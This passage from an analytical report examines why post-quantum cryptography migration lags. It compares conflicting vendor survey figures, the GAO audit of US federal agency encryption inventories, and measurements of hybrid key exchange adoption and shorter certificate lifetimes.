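Entrust also reports that 71 percent are testing (38 percent) or implementing (33 percent) the new algorithms, which does not fit the report's other figures. If that meant all respondents, more companies would be testing or implementing PQC than preparing for it. In the foreword, the figure covers only those who are preparing, which would make it 27 percent of the whole sample. But in the stages chart, which covers the same group, only 21 percent are testing, and there is no row for implementation. The share of all respondents that had at least reached testing is 8 percent or 27 percent, depending on which figure is right.

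### What DigiCert's 7 percent can mean

DigiCert's most quoted figure is that only 7 percent of respondents said more than half of their certificates used quantum-safe or hybrid cryptography, up less than two points from the year before. DigiCert wrote in its press release that deployment "remains stuck". The survey had 1,001 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 points on such a figure, so the growth could be zero or twice as large as reported.

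DigiCert's 7 percent is harder to interpret because the question was about quantum-safe certificates. A digital certificate is a file, signed by the authority that issues it, that ties a public key to the name of a website, person or device. Certificates therefore belong to the signature side of the migration, which is less urgent than protecting files from harvesting. A modern web connection establishes its secret key separately from the certificate, so a company could protect all of its traffic against harvesting, have no quantum-safe certificates, and be counted in the 93 percent.

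The answer also depends on who issues the certificates. Companies run internal authorities for their own networks and staff, and these can use any algorithm that the company's software accepts. A public website needs a browser-trusted certificate from an authority that follows the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. DigiCert's question does not distinguish between the two kinds, and the report does not say whether any public authority could issue a post-quantum certificate in May 2026.

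If public certificate authorities could not yet issue post-quantum certificates, no respondent's public websites had one, and the 7 percent can only be companies with many internal certificates or people who misunderstood the question. A security manager who knew that the company's web servers used hybrid key establishment, for example, might well have answered yes. If public authorities could already issue post-quantum certificates, the 7 percent would show how few customers had asked for them. Later evidence suggests that the limits were technical. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), published in October, says the research organization MITRE found that products already shipped with post-quantum key establishment but that signatures lagged behind. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much companies have neglected, though it does suggest that very few have finished.

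### Why the inventory figures run from 8 to 75 percent

Survey results differ more on cryptographic inventories, the first step of a migration, than on anything else. The lowest figure comes from Gartner, which found that only 8 percent of organizations had a usable inventory and fewer than one in four had made measurable progress. A DigiCert employee reported these findings in a TechRadar opinion article that gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. A Gartner analyst, also writing for TechRadar, says that 61 percent of organizations lack full visibility into their cryptographic systems, which leaves 39 percent that have it.

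Besides its May survey, DigiCert (2026) commissioned one from the research firm Omdia, covering more than 400 directors and senior executives at companies with over 1,000 employees. The certificate company Sectigo had the firm Censuswide survey 500 senior IT and security leaders in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026).

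| Survey | What respondents claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, reported in TechRadar | A usable cryptographic inventory | 8 percent |
| DigiCert and Omdia | A complete and current view of their certificates | 34 percent |
| Gartner, second figure, in TechRadar | Full visibility into cryptographic systems | 39 percent |
| Entrust | Visibility of 7 or more on a ten-point scale | 43 percent |
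| DigiCert, May survey | Had created a cryptographic inventory | 44 percent |
| Sectigo, reported by Help Net Security | A complete, up-to-date inventory of public website certificates | 62 percent |
| Axiad | A continuously updated inventory of cryptographic assets | 75 percent |

The survey results vary partly because their definitions differ. Certificates, which Sectigo asked about, are easier to list than all the cryptography in a company's software, which Gartner asked about. Entrust calls a score of 7 out of 10 "full or complete visibility", which is generous. Asking whether an inventory is "usable" sets a higher bar than asking whether one has been "created", because a spreadsheet compiled in 2024 may not help in planning a migration.

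But given the definitions, Axiad's 75 percent should be lower than DigiCert's 44 percent, because every company that keeps a continuously updated inventory must at some point have created one. Likewise, a company with a full inventory of its cryptography would also have a complete view of its certificates, yet DigiCert's survey of certificates produced the lower of its two figures. Omdia surveyed only large companies, which have more to keep track of, and that may explain the ten-point gap between DigiCert's figures.

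In Axiad's survey, 90 percent of CISOs and chief information officers claimed a continuously updated inventory, against 74 percent of directors and 33 percent of the security architects and engineers who handle the keys and certificates every day. Axiad warns that it reached only a few of these specialists, but the three groups ranked in the same order on every measure of readiness. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*, offers two explanations. Executives may be claiming a readiness their teams cannot confirm, or the specialists may not know about inventories compiled elsewhere in the company. The first seems likelier, since the specialists are among the people who would have to keep the inventory continuously updated.

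In Entrust's regional results, companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland were the most likely to be preparing, at 45 percent, and the least likely to report good visibility, at 33 percent. Entrust called this "somewhat surprising". Companies may be discovering gaps in their visibility once they start to look.

The respondents' seniority cannot explain Gartner's 8 percent, however, because Gartner's respondents were CISOs too. Nine in ten of the top executives Axiad surveyed claimed to have an inventory that is never out of date, while fewer than one in ten of Gartner's respondents claimed to have a usable one. Company size and country might explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from how the questions were worded and how readily people agree with flattering statements about their own departments.

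Axiad's and Sectigo's results contain evidence of such agreement. Axiad found that 22 percent of its respondents contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they were highly confident that every asset had an owner and later naming unclear ownership as a main obstacle. All of them had passed an attention check. In Sectigo's survey, 40 percent called themselves very prepared for more frequent certificate renewals, saying that they already had automated systems in place, but Help Net Security calculated that at most 35 percent automate more than half of their renewals. A third were extremely confident that they tracked every certificate, including those issued without the IT department's knowledge.

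Sectigo's figure for complete inventories rose from 28 percent in 2025, when it surveyed 272 people, to 62 percent a year later. New rules that shorten the life of certificates may have pushed companies to count them, but the two samples were different, so the rise may partly reflect who was surveyed. Ivezic (2026), in *State of Crypto Agility 2026*, notes the difference in samples when discussing another jump in the same survey, from 14 to 38 percent of organizations that had fully assessed which of their systems a quantum computer could attack.

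Most sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they report. Entrust recommends its own security platform in the paragraph about missing inventories, DigiCert's report ends with an advertisement for its discovery tools, and Axiad offers a readiness test. Gartner and PwC sell advice. High preparedness figures can help sellers as well as low ones. Axiad, for example, published its 75 percent to argue that executives are overconfident. The sponsors' commercial interest is therefore clearer in the headlines, which all describe a gap that a product could fill, than in the size of the numbers.

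The closest thing to an outside check is an audit of the US government, which found that only one of 24 federal agencies had fully compiled a prioritized inventory, according to MeriTalk. Companies may do better than agencies, but the audit is more consistent with Gartner's 8 percent than with Axiad's 75 percent.

### Budgets

Most companies say they have budgeted for the migration, though the amount can be as small as the fee for a consultant's first visit. In Sectigo's 2026 survey, 83 percent of respondents had allocated budget to quantum readiness for the coming year, according to *Security leaders brace for an overhaul of public key infrastructure* (Woollacott, 2026). Of those, 93 percent expected to spend more over the following two to three years. The year before, 90 percent of respondents had reported an allocation, but only 14 percent of respondents had fully assessed their systems.

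The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, surveyed 1,500 security professionals in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe (Help Net Security, *The quantum clock is ticking*, 2025). Nearly all of their organizations planned to spend money on post-quantum projects within two years. Most expected to devote 6 to 10 percent of their cybersecurity budget to research, tools or deployment, and more than half of the US organizations planned to devote at least 11 percent.

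That would be a serious commitment, but the same respondents' other answers give reasons to doubt it. Ninety-one percent of the businesses had no formal roadmap for the migration, and a company without one can hardly know what it will need to buy. More than half expected at least one post-quantum algorithm to be protecting their live data by 2026, including some in Britain and the United States that planned to spend nothing. The article attributes this to uncertainty about how to scope early investments, but the two answers can be consistent, since a supplier may switch on the new algorithm in a routine update.

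PwC's respondents give quantum security much lower priority. In the 2025 edition, fewer than 10 percent prioritized it in their budgets. In 2026, 18 percent of security and technology leaders placed it among their top five areas for investment, according to Voice&Data, whereas 58 percent of security leaders put AI among their top budget priorities. A project that took a tenth of the security budget would probably be among most companies' top five. So either the Trusted Computing Group surveyed unusually keen companies or its respondents reported what they thought they should spend.

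Lack of money is also a growing complaint. In Entrust's survey, 39 percent named an inadequate budget among their greatest concerns, up from 31 percent. Only 19 percent did in DigiCert's survey, but Entrust allowed three answers and DigiCert seems to have allowed one, since its percentages add up to about 100. Entrust suspects that the increase is due more to other worries easing than to a real shortage of money, since respondents who stop worrying about one thing can use that answer to name another.

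None of these sponsors reports what companies have spent, so the surveys come without a spending estimate like the one Federal Reserve analysts made for Y2K. Gartner has instead estimated the cost of delay, predicting that organizations that have not begun pilot projects by 2027 will pay at least 200 percent more for the full migration, or three times as much. IT-Online does not show how Gartner calculated this, and Gartner chose the 2027 date itself.

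### What companies give as their reasons

Surveys suggest that most company staff do not see the threat as remote, so this is unlikely to be why companies are slow. Of Entrust's respondents, 51 percent expect a quantum computer to break today's public-key encryption within five years, another 24 percent expect it within five to ten, and only 12 percent think it will never happen. In DigiCert's survey, half expect it within five years and 85 percent within ten. Both groups expect it sooner than the specialists surveyed by Mosca and Piani, who put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) within ten years at 28 to 49 percent.

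By Mosca's inequality, many of these respondents are already too late. The most common estimate among DigiCert's respondents, from 39 percent, was that the transition would take three to five years. If that is right and a CRQC arrives in five years, the last file that an organization sends under the old encryption will stay secret for at most two years, even if the organization starts the transition now. Yet most of Entrust's respondents work at organizations that have not started it.

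Respondents risk nothing by guessing in a questionnaire, and Entrust does not report whether those who expect an early CRQC work for the companies that are preparing. Respondents may also not control the budget. PwC found that CISOs rank quantum computing fourth among the threats they feel least prepared for, while respondents as a whole rank it seventh.

Keyfactor asked companies when they planned to act. Thirty-three percent planned to respond when the risks were more immediate, 24 percent were waiting to see what other companies did, and 2 percent had no plans. Companies in the first group need some sign that the risk has become more immediate. In 1998, everybody knew the date when the Year 2000 problem would arrive. There may be no such sign for the quantum threat if Babbush and colleagues are right that the last stages of progress could go quickly and partly in secret.

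Companies also wait for others partly because there is no common deadline, as there was for Y2K, so no company is visibly late and each can point to the rest. However, some of the 24 percent may have better reasons for waiting. The new encryption needs support at both ends of a connection, so a company gains little by moving before its partners. It may also save money by learning from others' mistakes, as Quiggin thinks Australia could have done before 2000.

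Thirty percent of Axiad's respondents were also waiting for clearer regulatory guidance before moving. Such guidance would normally include dates, but it would also settle which algorithms and products count as compliant, and Axiad does not distinguish between the two.

Respondents also gave reasons that would exist under any deadline:

- Old systems. This was the biggest barrier for 26 percent in DigiCert's survey, ahead of the effect on performance (19 percent). In the Trusted Computing Group's survey, 81 percent said that their cryptographic software libraries and the hardware modules that store their keys were not ready.
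- Skills. Lack of in-house expertise troubled 38 percent of Entrust's respondents, up from 28 percent, and about four in ten of Keyfactor's cited a shortage of skilled staff.
- Not knowing what they have. For 41 percent of Entrust's respondents this was among the greatest concerns, more than for any other answer.

Some old controllers don't have enough memory for post-quantum algorithms, and a deadline wouldn't change that. But difficulties like this make the work slow, which is a reason to start early. Companies in the 1990s also had unreliable lists of their systems and too few programmers, and they dealt with both problems once the year 2000 was close enough. If the same companies now treat these problems as reasons to wait, something else is probably also holding them back.

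Competing priorities are harder to classify, because they could reflect a missing deadline as easily as a real emergency. Any security department has more work than its staff can do, and a project without a due date will tend to lose to one that has one. Forty-two percent of Axiad's respondents named competing priorities, as did about four in ten of Keyfactor's. PwC lists competing demands, limited internal resources and poor understanding of the risk as the reasons given by those who had not started in 2025. Even among the 27 percent of Axiad's respondents who claimed to meet every measure of readiness, 48 percent complained of competing priorities.

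Lack of ownership may be one reason for slow adoption. Forty-six percent of Axiad's respondents could not name one person in charge of the migration, and 39 percent said a team shared the responsibility without a single owner. In Entrust's survey, the share worried about a lack of support from senior leaders and the board rose from 27 to 33 percent.

Companies have become less likely to cite doubts about the standards as a reason for delay. In 2025, 39 percent of Keyfactor's respondents blamed unclear industry standards. A year later, only 8 percent in DigiCert's survey called uncertainty about standards the biggest barrier, though the two questions differed. The share of Entrust's respondents who worried that the new algorithms might prove insecure also fell, from 40 percent to 32 percent. If these doubts had been a main cause of delay, more companies should have started as the doubts receded,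 but PwC's figures for the same period did not change.

The answers on offer also limit what the surveys can show. DigiCert asked for the biggest challenge in becoming quantum-safe and published eight answers, and Entrust published nine concerns. Neither list includes the lack of a deadline, so a respondent who thought it was the main reason would have had to choose something else. Keyfactor offered two answers that involved waiting, and 57 percent chose one of them. This is the strongest survey evidence that the lack of a deadline delays adoption, but it comes from one multiple-choice question asked by a company that sells certificate software, and ITPro does not give the sample size.

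No survey sponsor reports having asked whether a firm deadline would change a company's plans. The Trusted Computing Group came closest by asking what would speed up adoption. Its respondents ranked contractual requirements from customers and partners first and industry standards near the top, and many mentioned coming regulation. American respondents ranked security incidents surprisingly low. These companies apparently expect to move more because of customer or government requirements than because of attacks.

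## How US federal agencies answered an order to list their encryption

The surveyed companies chose when to start, and hardly anyone checked their answers. Since 2022, by contrast, the White House has required US federal agencies to list their vulnerable encryption every year and estimate the cost of replacing it, and auditors have compared their submissions with the requirements. The agencies' record is a test of whether a reporting deadline can get work done when no one knows when the threat will arrive.

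### What the agencies had to file

In May 2022 President Biden set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. That November the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that had collected the Y2K reports, issued *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Young, 2022), a memo usually called M-23-02. It gave each agency 30 days to put someone in charge and until 4 May 2023 to file an inventory of its vulnerable systems, with a new one due every year until 2035. Thirty days after each inventory, the agency had to estimate what migrating those systems would cost in the next financial year. The inventories went to CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) at the White House.

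Young limited the early inventories to systems that the government rates as "high impact", "high-value assets" whose loss would seriously hamper an agency's work, and other exposed systems, such as those holding data that would still be sensitive in 2035. National security systems were exempt. Young also encouraged agencies to test the new algorithms, which NIST had not yet finished. She set no date for the testing and no penalty for a late or incomplete inventory.

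In December 2022, Congress passed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which set deadlines for OMB too. OMB had 15 months to send Congress a strategy and a cost estimate, according to the text of the Act on Congress.wiki. It also had one year from NIST's first standards to tell the agencies to plan their migrations.

### How an agency makes the inventory

A network scanner connects to an agency's servers and records which encryption methods each server offers. Digital certificates are easy to process because each one states its algorithm and key length. Other tools search program code for cryptographic functions, or check a program's list of components (its "software bill of materials") for known cryptographic libraries. Staff have to look up everything else product by product or ask the supplier.

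Suppose an agency buys a program for handling grant applications. The program might use one library to protect its connections, another to encrypt stored files and a third to check that updates are genuine. A scanner would find only the first. The agency would have no source code to search for the others, and the supplier may have bought them from someone else. CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) warns that tools may miss cryptography embedded in software packages, customized applications and some operating systems. Young also counted any method a system could use, even one it kept only for old client software. A tool that watched ordinary traffic might never detect it.

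Young asked agencies for nine items on each system, not just the algorithm, and CISA thought tools could collect at most three of them.

| Item | What the agency records | Can a tool collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's identification number | No |
| 2 | Its impact rating (low, moderate or high) | No |
| 3 | Its number as a high-value asset, if it is one | No |
| 4 | Each vulnerable algorithm, what it does and its key length | In part |
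| 5 | Whether the software is commercial, government-made or custom, and who supplied it | Possibly |
| 6 | The operating system and version | Possibly |
| 7 | Who hosts the system | No |
| 8 | What data it holds and how long they need protection | No |
| 9 | Other notes | No |

Agencies should already have items 1 to 3 and 7 on file, but somebody who knows the records has to judge item 8, which gives the secrecy time in Mosca's inequality. Agencies had to leave out names that would reveal a system's purpose or location, presumably because a list of weak points would be useful to an attacker.

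### What officials claimed and what auditors found

A month after the first deadline, a news site asked the major agencies whether they had complied. The departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, and Health and Human Services said they were up to date. Agriculture and Education said they could not share an update, and the Treasury did not reply, according to FedScoop's *Are federal agencies' post-quantum cryptography preparations on track?*

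That December Nick Polk, an adviser to the government's chief information security officer, announced that the civilian government had, for the first time, a "comprehensive inventory" of the cryptography in its critical systems. He conceded that the first attempt was imperfect and expected each year's to improve, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies take 'most important' first step with inventorying cryptography*. In August 2024 the national cyber director, Harry Coker, praised the agencies' "commendable work" and said the real work of migration must now begin (*National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at White House Event on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2024).

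GAO audited the encryption inventories of 24 agencies, from large cabinet departments to smaller independent bodies, between February 2024 and September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. GAO drew three practices from OMB's guidance and judged each agency on them.

| Practice | Fully met | Partly met | Barely or not met |
|---|---|---|---|
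| Build a prioritized inventory and update it every year | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Estimate the funding needed | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Test post-quantum cryptography | 0 | 1 | 23 |

No agency met all three. The one agency that made some progress on testing had researched which suppliers' products it might try but had not tried any.

Most inventories left out some high-impact systems or high-value assets. Most also omitted some systems that hold data that would still be sensitive in 2035, or that use public-key cryptography to control access, according to Biometric Update. Some inventories had missing or inaccurate information about operating systems and hosting. Agencies already assign numbers to their high-value assets and should know who hosts their systems, so hidden cryptography explains only part of these gaps, and some came from poor record-keeping.

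Polk was right that the government had a starting point, since 23 of the 24 agencies had some kind of inventory, but only one agency's was comprehensive. In 1999, GAO likewise refused to count Medicare systems that a department had reported as ready for Y2K.

The original report was sensitive, and GAO spent a year working with ONCD on the public version of 6 October 2026. The audit's results therefore predate the executive order and OMB memorandum of June 2026, which set nearer dates for the migration. At the time of the audit, the agencies' only date for the migration itself was 2035. Biometric Update notes that the public version does not determine whether the agencies have since fixed the problems.

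### Why the inventories fell short

GAO blames a lack of expertise, missing procedures and missing plans for testing. Eighteen agencies said they lacked people who understood cryptography and how to inventory it, and none had a plan to fix this, according to MeriTalk. Twenty-three had no documented process for keeping an inventory up to date, so a system added or replaced after the annual filing could easily go unrecorded. One department struggled because its unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices.

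Nineteen agencies did not use automated tools. Officials at 15 agencies told GAO that it was too early to use them or that they were waiting for CISA to pick suitable ones. Young had wanted CISA's strategy for automated tools by November 2023, but CISA published it in August 2024, after two annual inventories were due. Even then, CISA wrote that it could not choose specific tools until vendors had announced what their products could do and testers had confirmed it.

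The officials who thought it was too early had some support. GAO wrote that experts consider a CRQC unlikely within ten years, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). That fits the survey GAO reproduced, but even the survey's lower average estimate, about a one-in-five chance, is a high risk for government secrets. An inventory is also the part of the migration that makes most sense to do early, since an agency needs it to estimate how long the rest will take.

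Shortages of expertise and tools can't fully explain why agencies lacked full inventories. Only one agency in the audit had a full inventory, so at least five of the six agencies that did not report a shortage of expertise fell short, as did at least four of the five that used automated tools. Missing procedures fit the results better, because 23 agencies lacked a documented process and 23 had incomplete inventories or none. The published figures don't show whether these were the same 23 agencies.

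GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, mostly about basics such as setting up processes for the inventory and for identifying funding. Twelve agencies agreed, two partly agreed and seven took no position. One agency rejected three of the four it received, and the Interior Department sent no reply. GAO stands by all 89 recommendations. It left the original letters of reply out of the public version of its report because they were sensitive. ONCD told GAO that it had always meant the inventories to become more detailed each year, and OMB said it expected to address the weaknesses in future guidance.

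### The $7.1 billion estimate

The government's only published estimate of the cost of migration is based on these inventories. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), sent to Congress that July, puts the total at about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars for 2025 to 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. Each agency estimated the cost of migrating the systems on its list, and ONCD projected a government-wide total from those figures. OMB calls the estimates a "rough order of magnitude" and does not explain the projection. ONCD must have extrapolated a good deal, since Young had asked agencies only for the next year's costs.

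The total is too low because agencies cannot estimate the cost of migrating systems missing from their inventories. GAO found that all 21 agencies with funding assessments acknowledged their figures were not fully accurate, and the other three agencies had no assessments. The estimate also covers only priority systems and excludes national security systems, for which the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were preparing their own figures.

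A significant part of the $7.1 billion would replace equipment that cannot run the new algorithms, such as devices with the old ones built into the hardware. This also pushes the figure up, because agencies would have replaced some of that equipment by 2035 anyway. OMB notes that many such upgrades were already under way. Y2K costs were hard to define for the same reason.

The $8.5 billion that federal agencies spent on Y2K, adjusted for inflation, is roughly twice the estimated cost of moving to post-quantum cryptography. The comparison is loose because it sets actual spending against a forecast based on incomplete lists.

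### What the yearly dates achieved

Agencies had due dates for their inventories and funding estimates but not for testing. By the time of the audit, 23 agencies had at least a rudimentary inventory and 21 had a funding estimate, but 23 had done nothing about testing. The due dates probably explain some of that difference. Testing was also harder, because NIST published its standards only during the audit and products took time to follow. But GAO gave credit just for researching the available products, and only one agency had done that.

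Agencies could still meet a filing date with an incomplete inventory. If a department left out forty systems in May 2024, nothing broke, and it could promise to do better in 2025. With Y2K, a similar omission would have come to light in January 2000. Agencies made much faster progress on Y2K, but they began reporting less than three years before January 2000. In 2025 they were ten years from 2035, so partial inventories do not put them behind the Y2K schedule. The danger is that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) could arrive before 2035, and that later migration cannot protect files copied in the meantime.

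Some of the causes GAO identified, such as a lack of expertise and written procedures, might have held the agencies back even under a much firmer deadline. Some obstacles were also outside their control. For example, independent laboratories must test security products before NIST certifies them, and OMB reported in 2024 that the queue had outgrown the programme's capacity. But agencies can train or hire experts, and almost three years after Young's order, none of the 18 that lacked them had a plan to do so. Their lack of expertise may therefore be partly a sign that the work had low priority, as with the companies that cited a lack of skills.

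OMB, which oversees the agencies, also missed its own deadlines. Its report to Congress was due by March 2024 and came out in July. Its instructions to plan the migration were due in August 2025, a year after NIST published its standards, and came out in June 2026, after a change of administration. Separately, GAO found in November 2024 that the documents making up the national strategy only partly met its criteria for such a strategy.

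In those instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), new OMB director Russell Vought wrote that agencies had already used their inventories to identify the old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. GAO's finding that only one inventory was complete makes that doubtful. Vought also called manual methods "often insufficient" and urged agencies to automate the search. His schedule includes the inventory in the first phase, in 2026 and 2027, although agencies' first inventories were due in May 2023.

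## Browser encryption and certificate lifetimes, two changes that went faster

While US agencies compiled incomplete lists of their encryption, a few companies changed how most web traffic establishes its keys, without a deadline. Some of the same companies also voted for a rule, with set dates, that makes every public website renew its certificate more often. Comparing the two changes helps separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of having few people to persuade.

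### How the new encryption reached most web traffic

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, the browser sends the server a list of methods it can use to agree on a secret key, and the server chooses one. Browsers that support post-quantum key establishment add a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768 to the list, which combines an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM. If the server doesn't support the hybrid, it chooses an older method and the page loads as usual. The hybrid works only with TLS 1.3, which was published in 2018.

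Protection therefore needs a change at both ends, and a few companies control a large part of each. Browsers connect to Cloudflare's network before reaching its customers' websites. Cloudflare enabled post-quantum encryption for all those websites in 2022, almost two years before NIST published the final standard (Cloudflare, 2026). At first hardly any visitors could use it. In early 2024 it protected about 2 percent of Cloudflare's TLS 1.3 connections, according to *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026).

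On the browser side, Cloudflare Radar's public dashboard, *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, lists Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132 as supporting the hybrid key exchange. Browsers usually update themselves, so most people began using it without making any decision. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth in use that followed to these updates.

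Cloudflare publishes separate figures for visitors' traffic and for origin servers, the customers' own machines from which it fetches pages. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) gives most of the early figures below, and InfoQ (2025) gives the 29 percent figure. The September figures come from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), and the December figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Both articles report what Cloudflare had announced.

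| When | Human traffic using post-quantum encryption | Origin servers supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Under 3 percent | Not given |
| Start of 2025 | 29 percent | Under 1 percent |
| February 2026 | Over 60 percent | About 10 percent |
| September 2026 | About 70 percent | About 15 percent |
| December 2026 | 73 percent | 18 percent |

The first column leaves out automated traffic. With bots included, the share was 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which used Cloudflare's data. The first column also covers only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare has to fetch the page from an origin server, it opens a second connection, which may use the old encryption.

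Subtracting one column from the other doesn't show how many visits lose their protection on the way. As GeekRadar points out, the first column counts requests, so busier sites weigh more, while the second counts every server once. If the busiest sites upgraded first, far more than 18 percent of visits could have protection on both connections.

Origin servers also improved partly because software defaults changed. According to Cloudflare, several widely used encryption libraries, including OpenSSL, began to offer the hybrid automatically in 2025, so companies could get it through a routine update even if no one there had thought about quantum computers. However, Cloudflare scans only origins that already run TLS 1.3, so the share among all origins must be lower than 18 percent.

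The change also added little delay, so companies needed little outside pressure to make it. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed connections to 328,290 websites with the hybrid and with its elliptic-curve half alone. The median difference was zero milliseconds, although the hybrid added about 1,100 bytes in each direction. Google had earlier found that Chrome took 4 percent longer to set up a connection on desktop computers with the hybrid.

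### What scanners find on companies' own machines

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested which sites had made the change, connecting to a million popular domains from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. Among the about 684,000 domains that answered with TLS 1.3 every time, the share that chose the hybrid by default rose from 31 to 47 and then to 49 percent, and no domain switched back. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found almost the same share, 49.3 percent, in its own set of domains.

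Both figures slightly overstate support for the hybrid, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues excluded about 75,000 domains that refused TLS 1.3 and therefore cannot use the hybrid. Including those domains lowers the March figure to about 44 percent.

The researchers then estimated who controlled each domain's encryption settings, using network addresses, hosting records and similar clues. Of the domains with the hybrid, 94 percent appeared to get it from an infrastructure provider. More than three-quarters of provider-managed domains used it, compared with fewer than one in ten self-managed domains. Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly accounted for nearly 70 percent of the adoption the researchers saw.

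They found no post-quantum signatures on these domains. This makes it less likely that many of the companies in DigiCert's survey had quantum-safe certificates on public websites, although 7 percent claimed to have them on a large scale. Signatures are also harder to change than key establishment because they depend on long-lived keys, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in its account of Cloudflare's plans.

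Scans that cover more than the large providers find much less support for the hybrid. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven services. The hybrid worked on 9.1 percent of the web servers that answered and on 7.4 percent of the directory servers, which companies use to look up staff and their accounts. It worked on fewer than 1 percent of mail servers, and on one of 8,602 machines offering Microsoft's remote desktop service. The researchers work for Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings.

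The researchers' method probably misses some support for the hybrid. A single address can serve many websites, and some servers answer properly only when the visitor names the site. Most Cloudflare domains used the hybrid when the researchers named the site, but when they contacted Cloudflare's addresses directly, they recorded no TLS 1.3 connection for 10,385 of 11,048. They treat the second result as a measure of origin servers, but it looks more like the effect of not naming a site, which could also have lowered the 9.1 percent.

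Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to servers remotely. Forescout, which sells tools for finding devices on company networks, found that 11.8 percent of the more than 160 million SSH servers on the public internet supported a post-quantum method in May 2026, up from 6.2 percent a year earlier. The number of servers with this support rose from 11.5 million to over 19 million. Most of that growth again came from a default, because OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, has preferred a post-quantum method since version 9.0.

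Forescout also found that, inside companies, half of ordinary IT devices had a version of OpenSSH with post-quantum support, compared with 16 percent of industrial control devices and 6 percent of medical ones. For TLS, the shares were 8 percent of IT devices and 0.8 percent of industrial ones. Forescout got the SSH figures by querying devices and the TLS figures by monitoring their traffic, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. But TLS is also harder to upgrade, because it is built into many separate applications that each have their own settings.

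| Measured by | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, reported by Tom's Hardware | Human connections to its network | 73 percent |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Popular domains with TLS 1.3 that choose the hybrid | 49 percent |
| Cloudflare, reported by Tom's Hardware | Customers' origin servers | 18 percent |
| Forescout | SSH servers on the public internet | 11.8 percent |
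| Haque and colleagues | Web servers at sampled addresses | 9.1 percent |
| Forescout | IT devices inside companies, TLS | 8 percent |
| Forescout | Industrial devices inside companies, TLS | 0.8 percent |

Adoption figures for health care depend heavily on what is measured. About half of health-related domains used the hybrid in Wickramasinghe and colleagues' scan, while Haque and colleagues found almost none among health-care organizations' web servers. A hospital can use Cloudflare to give its public website quantum-resistant encryption and still have old encryption on the machines that hold its patients' records.

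### Certificates that expire sooner

Browsers warn visitors away from a website whose certificate has expired. Until March 2026, a new certificate could be valid for up to 398 days. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules, voted to cut that limit in steps to 47 days by 2029. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule, and The SSL Store's *Industry to Shift to 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificate Validity by 2029* gives the number of renewals.

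| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | About 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | About 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | About 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 8 |

By 2029, once an issuer has checked that a customer controls its domain, it will also be able to reuse the result for at most 10 days. A company with 1,000 certificates would go from about 1,000 renewals a year to about 8,000, which is hard to do by hand.

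Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the change. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues mainly that certificates become less accurate as they age and that the systems for cancelling bad ones early are unreliable. Another reason applies directly to the quantum threat. If someone finds a weakness in an algorithm, the web can replace it much faster when certificates last 47 days than when they last more than a year.

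Browsers can enforce the limit in two ways. Each browser or operating system keeps a list of the issuers it trusts and can remove an issuer that breaks the Forum's rules, which would make that issuer's certificates useless to customers. The browser also reads the dates in every certificate and can reject one that is valid for too long. A company therefore cannot keep the old schedule by switching to a more lenient issuer.

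Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour, as did 25 issuers. Five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. Issuers had been less willing in 2019. *Draft Ballot SCXX* (2019), by Ryan Sleevi of Google, records that GlobalSign told him it did not favour a shorter limit and asked for a full list of the benefits. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC22* (2019) then failed because most issuers opposed it. After that, Apple announced that from September 2020 Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the industry complied.

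GlobalSign voted yes in 2025. Some issuers may have changed their minds on the merits, and several sell the automation that customers now need. But issuers had also learned that browser makers could impose a limit without their approval.

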